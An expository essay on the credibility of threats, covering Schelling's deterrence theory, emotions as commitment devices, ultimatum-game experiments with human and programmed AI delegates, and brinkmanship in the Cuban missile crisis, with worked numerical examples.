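# Anger, unpredictability and the credibility of threats, from human leaders to AI delegates

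## Why a rational threat may not be believed

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish whoever commits it. Parents, courts and trade unions all rely on it, and it was central to American strategy toward the Soviet Union from the late 1940s. Much of its theory dates from the Cold War, including its best-known puzzle. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, but carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too. Once the threat has failed, someone who calmly weighs the consequences may have no reason to carry it out.

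The economist Thomas Schelling set out this puzzle in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), along with several ways around it, including losing one's temper, judgement or control over events. Robert Frank, also an economist, later built a theory of the emotions on a similar idea, and some political leaders have tried to seem mad, hoping that others would take their extreme threats seriously. The puzzle now also applies to AI. If a government or firm lets an AI system bargain on its behalf, and the system never gets angry, opponents may conclude that they can safely defy it.

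### Threats, warnings and assurances

Schelling describes deterrence as influencing another party's choices by changing what that party expects one to do. He reserves the word "threat" for cases in which someone declares that he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser has reason to doubt it because the landowner would prefer not to shoot.

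Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone do, stop or undo something. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev, in a set of lecture notes titled *National Security Strategy* (2014), points out that it differs from deterrence in timing. A deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall until the demand is pointless. An opponent can still get around a deterrent threat through what strategists call salami tactics, advancing in steps so small that no single one seems to justify the punishment.

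Credibility is the target's estimate of the probability that the threatener will carry out the threat if the target defies it. It is separate from the ability to do harm, so a state with thousands of warheads may have very little credibility in a minor dispute. Assurance is the target's belief that it will escape punishment if it complies. A commitment device is anything that prevents the threatener from backing down later or penalises it for doing so.

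### A worked example

Suppose a challenger is considering a move against a defender, such as seizing a disputed island, and the defender has threatened to retaliate. The table shows what each side gains or loses, in arbitrary units, compared with nothing happening.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 0 |
| Challenge, and the defender lets it pass | +10 | −20 |
| Challenge, and the defender retaliates | −90 | −100 |

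Game theorists solve a situation like this by backward induction, starting from the last decision. That decision belongs to the defender, and by then the challenge has already happened. The defender loses 20 by letting it pass and 100 by retaliating, so a defender who cares only about these numbers lets it pass. The challenger can work this out, expects to gain 10, and goes ahead. The defender loses 20, but would have lost nothing if the challenger had believed the threat.

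A bigger punishment does not solve this by itself. If retaliation made the challenger lose 900 instead of 90, the defender would still rather lose 20 than retaliate and lose 100, so the challenger would still go ahead. Schelling and Slantchev both reject the idea that a threat must hurt its target more than its maker, so the defender's slightly greater loss from retaliation does not explain the problem. A driver in an old car will give way to a new one if he believes that its owner would rather crash than yield. A threat works when the target expects the punishment and the punishment is bad enough to deter them.

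How strongly must the target expect it? Let q be the probability that the challenger assigns to retaliation. A challenge then brings 10 with probability 1 − q and −90 with probability q, which averages 10 − 100q. Staying put brings 0. The challenge stops paying once q reaches 0.1, so anything above a 10% chance of retaliation deters. In general, with G for the gain from defying an empty threat and L for the loss from defying a real one, the average return on a challenge is (1 − q)G − qL, which falls to zero at

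q = G / (G + L).

Schelling arrived at the same threshold in the form 1/(1 + X), where the challenger's gain is 1 and the loss is X. In the example X is 9, so the threshold is 10%, and a challenger who is 85% sure that the defender is bluffing should stay at home. The calm defender fails to meet even this low threshold, because backward induction puts q at zero.

The threshold can be higher. Slantchev works through a crisis in which the challenger has already escalated and would lose 10 by retreating. If it attacks, it gains 10 if the defender gives way and loses 15 if war follows. Compared with retreating, attacking could leave it 20 better off or only 5 worse off, so the probability of war must reach 20/25, or 80%, to deter it. A tougher challenger that would lose only 5 in a war prefers war to retreat, so no probability of war will deter it. A threat must be much more convincing to deter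 a target that would lose a great deal by complying than one that merely has to leave things alone.

All of this assumes that the challenger knows the stakes and compares average payoffs. Schelling defended the assumption of rational behaviour as a productive way to build theory, without claiming that leaders are cool-headed. He also observed that threats often cannot control madmen and small children. So even if a touch of madness helps the side that makes a threat, madness in the target can make the threat useless.

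### Three ways to reach ten per cent

The defender can remove its own choice. Schelling gives the case of a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. Once the other driver realises this, he has to yield. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which looks at who still had the power to prevent an accident. A commitment leaves that power, and the unpleasant decision, with the opponent. In a familiar version, two drivers race toward each other in the game of Chicken and one visibly removes the steering wheel. Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment* that such a commitment has to be observable and irreversible. A driver who keeps a spare wheel under the seat has not committed himself, and one who discards the wheel in the dark, where the other driver cannot see it, has only made a crash more likely. If both drivers discard their wheels at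 once, they collide.

In Slantchev's version of Chicken, each side loses 5 if both escalate, and a side that escalates alone gains 1 at the other's expense. In the outcome he considers most realistic, each player escalates one time in five and loses 0.2 on average. A player who can first make his own retreat impossible gains the full 1, because the opponent then backs down.

A threatener can also remove the choice by giving it to somebody else. Schelling suggests an agent whose pay or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further costs. Such an agent is a delegate, a person or system that acts for a principal under instructions the principal cannot easily change. In the example, the delegate would retaliate even though its principal would not want to. But the target must understand the arrangement. Slantchev notes that an autocrat may refuse to believe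 that Congress has left an American president no choice.

A commitment to retaliate can lead to a large loss if it fails to deter the challenger, though it does little harm while it works. Suppose the challenger might go ahead whatever the defender does, perhaps because the message never arrived. A defender who is certain to retaliate loses 100 if this happens, whereas one who makes no threat loses 20 every time. The commitment is worth making only if the chance of failure is below one in five.

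A rational threat may not be believed, which is one reason to create a risk that nobody fully controls instead. Schelling calls this the threat that leaves something to chance. The defender enters a situation, such as a limited war or a military alert, in which accident, panic or misunderstanding may lead to disaster. It does not claim that it will choose to retaliate. Brinkmanship is the open use of this method, with each side raising the shared danger until one gives way.

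In the example, a 12% chance of disaster is enough to deter. If the challenger goes ahead anyway, the defender loses 29.6 on average (88% of 20 plus 12% of 100), instead of the 100 it would lose if disaster were certain. The threat is worth making as long as the chance that it fails is below about two in three. This smaller threat suits a defender who is unsure how its opponent will respond.

Leaving war to chance makes a threat smaller, but the defender must still be unable to call off the danger after the challenge. Otherwise a calm defender will call it off, and the challenger knows it. The gains can also be small. In Slantchev's crisis model, the defender does not know whether it faces the weaker or the tougher challenger. When it can threaten only certain war, it should resist if it thinks the chance of a tougher challenger is below 80%. When it can threaten a probability of war instead,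 that threshold rises to about 83%. Slantchev thinks even this gain is worth having when the stakes are high enough.

The third method changes the person who decides, because anger alters what the outcomes are worth to them. The defender loses 20 units by giving way and 100 by retaliating. If anger makes giving way feel more than 80 units worse than its material loss, the defender will choose to retaliate without having to be bound to do so. Schelling mentions that a threatener might pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the damage to himself, but he suspects that this option is "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

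Concern for its reputation can also change a defender's payoffs. If giving way now would invite more than four further challenges, each with a loss of 20, its future losses would exceed 80, and even a calm defender would do better by retaliating. Slantchev gives three conditions for this, all of which he regards as hard to achieve: the parties must care enough about the future, they must expect to go on dealing with each other for a long time, and a reputation earned in one place must count in another.

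Methods of making a threat credible can support one another. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, tells of an anarchist chemist in London who always carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the trigger. The police know this and leave him alone. A young companion asks why they would believe he would blow himself up, and the chemist replies that it comes down to character. The explosives give him the means to carry out the threat, but he could still choose not to, so his safety also depends on what the police think of him.

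The source of the probability makes no difference to the challenger. Suppose it sees a 4% chance that the response is automatic, a 4% chance that some officer panics, and a 4% chance that the leader wants revenge. If these are independent, the chance that at least one brings retaliation is about 11.5%, which is above the threshold even though none would deter alone. For the same reason, violent defenders can protect mild ones. If 12 in every 100 defenders have violent tempers and challengers cannot tell which, the other 88 are equally protected.

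### When complying is not safe either

So far we have assumed that the challenger is safe if it behaves. Schelling stresses in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that threats depend on this. The pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour, and the threat works together with an assurance, perhaps only implicit, that compliance will bring relief. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he adds that, with nuclear weapons, a state that fears a surprise attack whatever it does may strike first to avoid being disarmed.

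Some threats inherently endanger even people who obey them. Schelling imagines a driver who speeds up and refuses to slow down until an armed hitchhiker throws his gun out of the window. The car may crash before the hitchhiker has had time to understand the demand. Schelling also compares such threats to a watchdog that bites innocent passersby as well as intruders. His calculation includes the harm these accidents do to the person making the threat but doesn't change the threshold at which the target complies, even though the target can consider them too.

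Let a be the probability that punishment strikes a challenger who complies, and suppose it does the same damage L as deliberate retaliation. Complying is now worth −aL on average instead of 0. The threat deters if (1 − q)G − qL is lower than −aL, which gives a new threshold:

q = (G + La) / (G + L).

With the numbers of the example, the required probability of retaliation is 0.1 + 0.9a, where a is the risk of accidental punishment. A 5% risk raises it from 10% to 14.5%. If the watchdog is half as likely to bite a passerby as an intruder, its chance of biting an intruder has to exceed about 18%. If it is equally likely to bite either, it cannot deter intruders however often it bites, because they face the same risk on the pavement.

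Each percentage point of accidental war risk also lowers the defender's average payoff by 1 unit, even when the challenger behaves. At 20%, the defender loses as much as it would by tolerating the challenge. A reputation for wild behaviour therefore helps a defender only to the extent that the target's conduct changes the odds of war. A general fear of what the defender might do next raises both a and q, so the target gains little by complying.

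### Calm, predictable and unwilling

A defender can be calm, predictable or unwilling, and these properties are easy to confuse. It is calm if it decides by weighing consequences, without anger or fear. It is predictable if the target can foresee how it will respond. It is unwilling if, when challenged and free to choose, it would rather let the challenge pass. The defender in the original example has all three properties, so it is natural to blame its calm for the failure of its threat. The table separates them, using the same payoffs.

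| Defender | Calm | Predictable | Willing to retaliate | Chance of punishment after a challenge | Chance of punishment after compliance | Deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the immediate costs, free to choose | Yes | Yes | No | 0% | 0% | No |
| Has irreversibly bound itself to retaliate | Yes | Yes | No, but has no choice | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Has tied its response to a one-in-five lottery it cannot stop | Yes | Only the odds | No, but has no choice | 20% | 0% | Yes |
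| Expects more than four further challenges if it gives way | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Always takes revenge | No | Yes | Yes | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Lashes out at random | No | No | At times | 20% | 20% | No |

A calm defender's threat is empty only if, when the time comes to carry it out, giving way would be better for the defender and the defender is still free to do so. Predictability hurts only a defender that others expect to back down, and it helps one that is bound to act because, as Schelling notes, the more certain a threat is to be carried out, the less likely it is that anyone will have to do so.

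The word "irrational" blurs these differences further. Schelling lists inconsistent values, faulty calculation, poor communication, random influences on decisions and conflicting aims within a group. These affect a threat in different ways. A thirst for revenge makes punishment more likely only after a challenge, while random violence is equally likely whether or not the other side complies. A challenger facing the defender in the last row loses 10 on average by going ahead and 18 by holding back, so it goes ahead.

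## Angry refusals in the ultimatum game

Economists can study costly punishment with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues described in 1982. One of two strangers (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum such as $10, and the other (the responder) accepts or refuses. If she accepts, they split the money as he proposed. If she refuses, neither gets anything.

A refusal hurts the responder as well as the proposer, so the threat to refuse has the weakness Schelling saw in other threats. A responder who cares only about money will accept one cent rather than nothing, so a proposer who knows this will offer one cent. People rarely play this way. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) summarises earlier experiments in which proposers usually offered 40 to 50 per cent of the money and responders usually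 refused offers of about 20 per cent.

Suppose a responder resents getting less than the proposer, and each dollar of the difference bothers her as much as losing 50 cents. If she accepts x dollars out of 10, the proposer keeps 10 − x and she is 10 − 2x behind. Accepting is therefore worth

x − 0.5(10 − 2x) = 2x − 5

to her, while refusing is worth 0. She accepts $2.50 or more and refuses anything less. An offer of $2, for example, is worth −1 to her.

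Now let q be the share of responders who feel this way, and suppose the rest are calm and will take anything. A proposer who cannot tell them apart has two sensible offers. If he offers $2.50, everybody accepts and he keeps $7.50. If he offers next to nothing, he keeps almost $10 when the responder is calm and gets nothing when she is angry, which averages 10(1 − q). The $2.50 offer is better once 7.50 exceeds 10(1 − q), which happens when more than a quarter of responders are angry. (This is the deterrence threshold G/(G + L), with a gain of 2.50 and a loss of 7.50.)

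If 20 in every 100 responders are angry, the proposer averages $8 by offering almost nothing, so the calm ones get almost nothing. If 30 are angry, he would average only $7 that way, so he offers everyone $2.50 and keeps $7.50. The 70 calm responders get $2.50 each without having to refuse anything, because the proposer might be facing one of the other 30.

Some of the generosity in these games has nothing to do with refusals. De Melo and colleagues also used the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. Their 197 online participants, all playing as proposers, offered an average of 8.27 lottery tickets out of 20 in the ultimatum game and 5.34 in the impunity game. Only the difference of about three tickets can count as evidence about threats, because proposers offered the other five even when responders could not punish them.

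### Emotions as guarantors

In an essay from the 1980s, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described emotions as a guarantee that people will do what they threaten or promise. Threats and promises need a guarantee because they have to be carried out after the other side has acted. A responder who cares only about money gains nothing by refusing a mean offer, and a dishonest seller gains nothing by handing over a car that the buyer has already paid for. Anger can make the responder want to refuse, and guilt can make the seller want to deliver. Hirshleifer had written in 1977 about the importance of having the last word, which both the responder and the seller have here.

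As with Schelling's watchdog, anger helps the responder only if it depends on what the proposer does. A responder who hated the proposer whatever he offered would give him no reason to be fair.

Robert Frank turned the idea into a theory of why people have such emotions. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, looks for the tastes that would serve people best when they need to commit to something that will later seem unattractive. His example is blushing. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a person known to blush has a great advantage when he needs others to trust him.

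Frank's book *Passions Within Reason* followed in 1988. Collins (2012) explains Frank's argument in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*. Guilt keeps a person to a bargain when a dispassionate calculation favours cheating, and anger makes him punish a cheat when calculation favours letting the matter drop. Both emotions matter most for people who give too much weight to the present, since the temptation to cheat is immediate and the benefits of a good reputation come later. According to Collins, Frank thinks humans evolved these emotions rather than better foresight because evolution adapts what already exists. Impatience may still have been useful in other situations, and emotions could restrain it where it did harm.

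Frank applied the argument to nuclear weapons in a passage that a 1989 review in The New York Review of Books quotes. A country that has suffered a first strike is like the calm defender described earlier, because retaliating would go against its interests. The reviewer concludes that the deterrent works only if the attacker expects revenge whether or not it would do any good. It can then be rational to predispose oneself to behave irrationally.

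In the $10 game, however, proposers who cannot tell angry responders from calm ones make everyone the same offer, so hidden anger gives no advantage. Angry responders do no better than calm ones when the offer is $2.50, and slightly worse when it is lower, because they refuse it. Frank's theory therefore depends on proposers being able to see the anger, in which case they offer $2.50 to angry responders and next to nothing to calm ones.

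A calm responder could then gain almost $2.50 by looking angry. Suppose that 12 in every 100 responders are truly angry and some of the others imitate them. The proposer should give in to an angry face as long as more than a quarter of the angry faces are genuine, which is true while fewer than 36 responders are faking. With more fakers than that, he should ignore angry faces, and the truly angry lose their advantage too. If a convincing imitation takes effort or practice that a calm responder values at more than $2.50, he won't attempt it. Frank's argument therefore requires emotions to be hard to fake as well as visible.

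Frank allows for some fakers. If everyone is honest, nobody bothers to check, and cheats thrive. If cheats are everywhere, the few honest people take great trouble to find one another and gain from trading among themselves, so neither type disappears. Collins accepts this reasoning but doubts that faking is hard enough to keep the signal reliable, since many psychopaths manage to seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may remain uncommon because others find them out and stop dealing with them. In that case, reputation would explain much of what Frank attributes to emotion.

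### A disputed piece of game theory

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, think that Frank noticed something real but explained it with a faulty model. They read him as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of constrained maximisation, which holds that a rational person could adopt a disposition to cooperate with others who share it, and keep to it even when cheating would benefit them more. Ross and Dumouchel agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that nobody can make consistent mathematical sense of games that allow this.

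In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If guilt takes 3 off the value of cheating a cooperator, doing so is worth 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. A player who feels this guilt has no temptation to resist when the other cooperates, so she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. If both players feel it, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does.

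Ross and Dumouchel conclude that emotions can work as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. They see emotions as social signals that get their meaning from cultural convention and help people settle which of several possible games they are playing. They reject Frank's view that emotions are inner states that show on the face.

The angry responder fits this description well. She refuses $2 because accepting it is worth −1 to her, so she is acting on her preferences. The proposer doesn't know whether he is facing her or someone who would be glad of the $2. The criticism removes the paradox of an irrational act that benefits the person who does it, but she still gets a better offer if he believes she is angry. A 1989 article in the New York Review of Books had made a related complaint, that Frank switches between calling emotional behaviour irrational and explaining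 why it is rational to have emotions.

If Ross and Dumouchel are right, a scowl is more like a word than a blush. Anyone can produce one at will, so its reliability must come from something other than being hard to fake, such as the consequences for people who misuse it. This fits Collins's suspicion that reputation matters more than Frank allows.

A different objection is that anger may not last. Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, compare an imagined bomber who acts from outrage with one who has already recorded a video announcing his attack. The first may falter at the critical moment, while the second would bring ostracism on himself and his family by backing out, even if his feelings had changed. They call the first kind of commitment subjective and the second objective, and argue that signals based on objective commitment are more reliable. They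 also reserve the term "commitment device" for deliberate actions, such as an alcoholic taping his demotion letter to the drinks cabinet so that he keeps feeling ashamed, and don't apply it to emotions. On the broader definition used here, anger is a commitment device if it makes backing down painful, but only for as long as it lasts.

### Real anger, acted anger and written threats

Experiments have tested whether people treat anger as evidence that a threat is genuine. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an online ultimatum game for one dollar in which the responder could send a written demand and a short video before the proposer made an offer. The responder was in fact an actress, who looked angry in some videos and neutral in others, and demanded either 50 or 70 per cent of the money.

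When the actress playing the responder demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more on average if she looked angry. Her expression made no difference when she demanded 50 per cent. Responders often refuse less than half anyway, so proposers had reason to believe the smaller demand whatever her expression. If the angry face had simply intimidated people or made them feel guilty, it should have raised offers in both cases. The result supports Hirshleifer's idea of anger as a guarantor of threats, but the researchers had trained the actress to produce the expression, which shows that someone with enough skill can produce that guarantee on request.

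Côté, Hideg and van Kleef found in *The Consequences of Faking Anger in Negotiations* (2013) that negotiators who faked anger without feeling it faced higher demands than those who showed no emotion, because the other side trusted them less. Negotiators who worked themselves up until they felt some of the anger faced lower demands. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that proposers can often detect a bad imitation, which makes faking anger harder, though not impossible, and a leader who feigns madness has the same problem.

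In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) ask how a threat in plain words could become credible by itself. In their model, a person is frustrated when the best result still available falls short of what he expected, and frustration makes him want to reduce the other player's money. In one of their games, the first player can share, which gives her $7 and the second player $13, or grab. If she grabs, he can accept $3 while she keeps $17, or punish her so that both get nothing.

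If he expected her to share, he was counting on $13 and can now get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 3 − θ × 10 × 17 to him, where θ measures how much he wants to take his frustration out on her. Punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he feels no frustration and accepts the $3 whatever his θ. Once he has threatened to punish a grab, he expects her to share, so if she grabs he is angry enough to carry out the threat.

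Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the model on 294 people at Virginia Tech, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. In half the sessions, the second player could send the first a message. Across all versions of the game, first players shared 58 per cent of the time when messages were possible and 41 per cent when they were not. In the simplest version, they shared after 66 per cent of threats and 46 per cent of other messages. When first players grabbed instead, second players who had made a threat punished them 43 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had sent another message.

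Part of this gap may exist because the people who made threats would have punished anyway. Second players punished about 30 per cent of grabs whether or not they could send messages. But that figure can mislead, because it covers only people whose partners grabbed. In the simplest version, second players' stated plans to punish rose from an average of 38 per cent without messages to 45 per cent with them, which is some evidence that threatening to punish makes people more willing to do it.

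Second players did not carry out most of the threats that first players defied, yet threats still worked. In the version described above, a first player who cares only about money should share if she thinks the chance of punishment is above 10/17, or 59 per cent. This threshold ranges from 53 to 67 per cent across the five versions that Dufwenberg and colleagues used. Second players who had made threats carried them out less often than the threshold, but when messages were allowed, first players put the chance of punishment at 60 per cent on average. Because first players overestimated how vengeful their partners were, their partners made more money.

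Frank also had evidence about calmer people, from an experiment described in The New York Review of Books. Students of commerce and economics were more likely than other students to make unfair offers in the ultimatum game, and slower to refuse them. Frank admitted that they might have treated the game as an economics puzzle, but he suspected that the subject attracts less emotional people. Under either explanation, a proposer who knew that a partner studied commerce or economics could offer less.

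### Refusing through a machine

A responder may feel less anger at an unfair offer if it comes from a computer. Alan Sanfey and colleagues found that people accepted unfair offers from computers more often than from humans, which they attributed to weaker negative emotion. De Melo and colleagues point out that the participants didn't know whether the computer was choosing at random or imitating human behaviour, and that people tolerate an unfair result more easily if they think nobody intended it. In an earlier experiment, de Melo and other colleagues described the computer as acting intentionally, and participants accepted unfair offers from it as often as from humans.

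In the 2018 experiments, the computer was described as an agent acting for another participant. People accepted 52 per cent of unfair offers from such agents and 50 per cent from humans in one experiment, and 49 and 51 per cent in another. Neither difference is statistically significant. A proposer who makes an unfair offer through a program therefore shouldn't expect a milder reaction, at least when the responder knows that a person will get the money.

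The same experiments also put a machine on the responder's side. Every participant received a scripted offer of 2 or 3 out of 20 lottery tickets for a $30 prize. Some decided when the offer arrived. Others programmed an agent beforehand by marking which offers, from 0 to 20 tickets, it should accept, and the agent only applied this list. In the later experiment, a third group marked the same list without any mention of an agent, a procedure experimental economists call the strategy method.

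| Experiment by de Melo and colleagues | Participants | Decided when the offer arrived | Decided in advance, no agent | Decided through a programmed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair offers accepted | 198 | 62% | – | 39% |
| Unfair offers accepted, with a third group | 300 | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Agreement reached with a stubborn negotiator | 96 | 44% | – | 23% |

People who programmed agents refused far more often than people who faced the offer directly. The computer itself seems to have made no difference, since people who decided in advance without an agent behaved almost the same as those who programmed one. De Melo and colleagues think that people who must decide about every possible offer look for a consistent rule, and that fairness gives them one. The acceptance rates in the table are averages over the ultimatum game and the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share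 even if the offer is refused. In the ultimatum game alone, participants across all conditions accepted 32 per cent of the unfair offers. At that rate, a proposer who tries to keep 17 or 18 of the 20 tickets gets fewer than six on average.

This fits poorly with the explanation based on anger. In the model of Dufwenberg and colleagues, a person who lists his responses in advance has not yet been disappointed, so he should punish less than someone who has just seen his partner grab the money. They rejected this procedure, the strategy method, for that reason, and cite research by Brandts and Charness in which it gave significantly different results when punishment was costly. De Melo and colleagues, however, cite a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, who found that the strategy method increases refusals. The direction of the effect may depend on the game, but refusals that participants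 programmed in advance are hard to describe as outbursts.

Angry refusals could come from a moral rule combined with resentment. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) models responders who may dislike getting less than the proposer and may also ask what would happen if everybody acted as they do. In the model, a responder who doesn't mind getting less accepts every offer, however much weight she gives the moral question. If she does mind, giving that question more weight raises the lowest offer she will accept. Someone could write both the dislike and the moral question into a delegate's instructions without feeling angry at the time.

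In the negotiation experiment, participants sold a consignment of mobile phones to a scripted buyer who never offered more than about a fifth of the 760 available points. Anyone who failed to reach an agreement got no lottery tickets. In the last round, agents were still demanding 484 points on average, against 307 for people negotiating directly. The agents' programmed firmness left them with nothing 77 per cent of the time. It could have helped only by changing the buyer's offers, which followed a script.

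When the 197 participants mentioned earlier played as proposers, they offered 7.27 tickets to human responders and 6.34 to agents representing other people, yet in the later experiments agents were more likely to refuse. The lower offers may reflect less sympathy for a more distant person, or a belief that a program will accept a low offer. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic delegation*, found something similar in an ultimatum game with delegates. Responders ended up with a smaller share when others couldn't see their instructions to their delegates, because others thought the delegates more willing to accept a tough offer. A firm instruction does not deter a proposer who doesn't know about it, so one possible remedy is software that lets the other side read the instruction.

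In a 2011 experiment, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch had people negotiate with computer agents that showed anger, happiness or no emotion, through either text or facial expressions. Participants conceded more to the angry agents than to the happy ones, even though they knew they were dealing with computers. This is some evidence against the idea that anger persuades by revealing an inner state, and it fits better with Ross and Dumouchel's view of emotion as a conventional signal. However, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch found in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers* that people gave more money to a human than to a computer, so people don't treat the two equally.

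A language model can change how it plays when someone changes its prompt, unlike a list of acceptable offers. Psychologists have found that sadness and disgust make people refuse more unfair offers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports similar shifts in most of the models tested when researchers induced one of these emotions before presenting a neutrally worded offer. The paper cautions that the models may be reproducing what their training data contain about a famous experiment. Either way, a refusal rate that rises with one prompt could presumably fall with another, so unless the principal also controls the prompt, an emotion induced this way is a weak guarantee that the model will refuse unfair offers.

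Delegation may weaken promises more than threats. Guilt is supposed to keep people honest, but a laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) suggests that people shed guilt more easily when they delegate a decision to a machine than to another person. People's instructions to their delegates may also be unstable, since Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that interacting with an artificial agent can change, sometimes dramatically, which negotiating tactics people approve of for their representatives.

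*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which humans and AI agents play the ultimatum game and successful strategies spread. AI responders with a preset fair-minded rule lead both proposers and responders to full fairness. AI proposers with such a rule have much less effect, because a generous offer gives human responders no reason to insist on fairness. The model does not require refusers to be angry, and it is consistent with the $10 example, where a minority of dependable refusers was enough to raise every responder's offer.

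### From ten dollars to deterrence

Participants in most of these games were anonymous and did not expect to meet the same partner again, so they had little reason to build a reputation, but they still punished unfairness. This is good evidence against the assumption that nobody carries out a threat when doing so would hurt them. It doesn't show how often a government would, because a government has much more to lose.

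In the simplest game that Dufwenberg and colleagues ran, without messages, second players punished 65 per cent of grabs when it cost them $1 and 8 per cent when it cost them $5. The cheaper punishment also followed a more insulting split ($19 to $1, compared with $15 to $5), so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the price and how much from the insult.

The responder in the $10 example gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer, whereas the defender in the earlier table has to give up 80 units to take 100 away from the challenger. Suppose we put the responder in the defender's place, still counting each unit of difference as half a unit of loss. If she lets the challenge pass, she has lost 20 and is 30 behind the challenger, which feels like −35. If she retaliates, she has lost 100 and is 10 behind, which feels like −105, so she lets it pass. To prefer retaliation, she would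 have to resent the difference more than eight times as strongly as we assumed. Someone whose anger reliably leads them to punish a mean offer may therefore do nothing to deter an attack.

The rules of the game also protect both players in ways that a crisis does not. A threat works only if its target expects to avoid punishment by complying, and a proposer who offers half can be almost sure that the responder will accept. A refusal ends the game, so the proposer cannot respond to it. In a crisis, a state that suffers retaliation can strike again, so a defender deciding whether to carry out its threat may not know how much it will lose.

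## The Cuban missile crisis and threats left to chance

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy demanded their removal and ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop further weapons shipments. Neither he nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could sensibly choose to start a nuclear war over the island. Yet on 28 October, six days after Kennedy announced the quarantine, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles.

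The usual explanation, as the political scientists Pauly and McDermott summarise it, is that the quarantine made it more likely that someone would open fire, and Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to live with that risk. Kennedy was already thinking in these terms during the Berlin crisis a year earlier, when he wrote to NATO's supreme commander that the Soviets must be made to see "the great risks of escalation to nuclear war". He admitted in the same letter that the allies would only partly control when, and on what scale, anyone used nuclear weapons.

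Risk was only one reason Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy also promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

### Two climbers on one rope

Kennedy was in the position of the calm defender, whose threat is not credible while he is free to back down. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the uncertainty in such a threat must therefore come from "somewhere outside of the threatener's control", such as an accident, a third party or confusion within a government.

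In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagined two mountaineers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But either can step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance on loose gravel. The ground might give way, so the climber who can tolerate less risk has a reason to give in. He described the brink as a curved slope, because a climber who knew exactly where a sharp edge was could stand beside it safely. His purest real example of this tactic was a fighter pilot who "buzzes" another aircraft, flying so close that the two might collide.

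The political scientist Marika Landau-Wells criticises the image of roped climbers in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023). Climbers do not usually start out as enemies, so the comparison leaves out how a crisis begins. She also notes that, as with Schelling's watchdog, a risk that exists with or without the threat gives nobody leverage.

### How much risk each side will accept

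A side's critical risk is the highest chance of disaster it would accept rather than give way. To find it, divide what the side would lose by giving way instead of winning by what it would lose through disaster instead of winning:

critical risk = (winning − giving way) / (winning − disaster).

For the challenger in the first section's example, this again gives 10%. The defender gets 0 by winning, −20 by giving way and −100 in a disaster, so its critical risk is 20/100, or 20%.

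| Chance of disaster if neither gives way | Challenger's average from holding out (giving way: 0) | Defender's average from holding out (giving way: −20) | Who prefers to give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | −5 | Neither |
| 15% | −5 | −15 | Challenger |
| 25% | −15 | −25 | Both |

Any risk of disaster between 10% and 20% favours the defender. The defender would lose more than the challenger in a disaster, but it would also lose more by giving way, so it can bear more risk.

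These figures assume that each side expects the other to back down unless disaster happens first. If each side sees only an even chance that the other will back down, the challenger's limit falls to about 5% and the defender's to about 11%. The defender still has the advantage, but at a lower level of danger.

Risks already survived do not count in the next decision. Suppose that each day of the crisis carries a 3% chance of disaster, and that the challenger always expects the defender to give way the next day. The challenger holds out each day because 3% is well below the most risk it will accept. After four days the two sides have run a total risk of about 11.5% without settling anything. The defender can force a decision by raising the daily risk from 3% to 6% and then to 12%. The challenger gives way at the third step, but by then both sides have already run a risk of almost 9%.

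If the challenger had known the defender's limit, it could have given way at the start. Brinkmanship takes time and becomes dangerous partly because neither side knows how much risk the other will accept.

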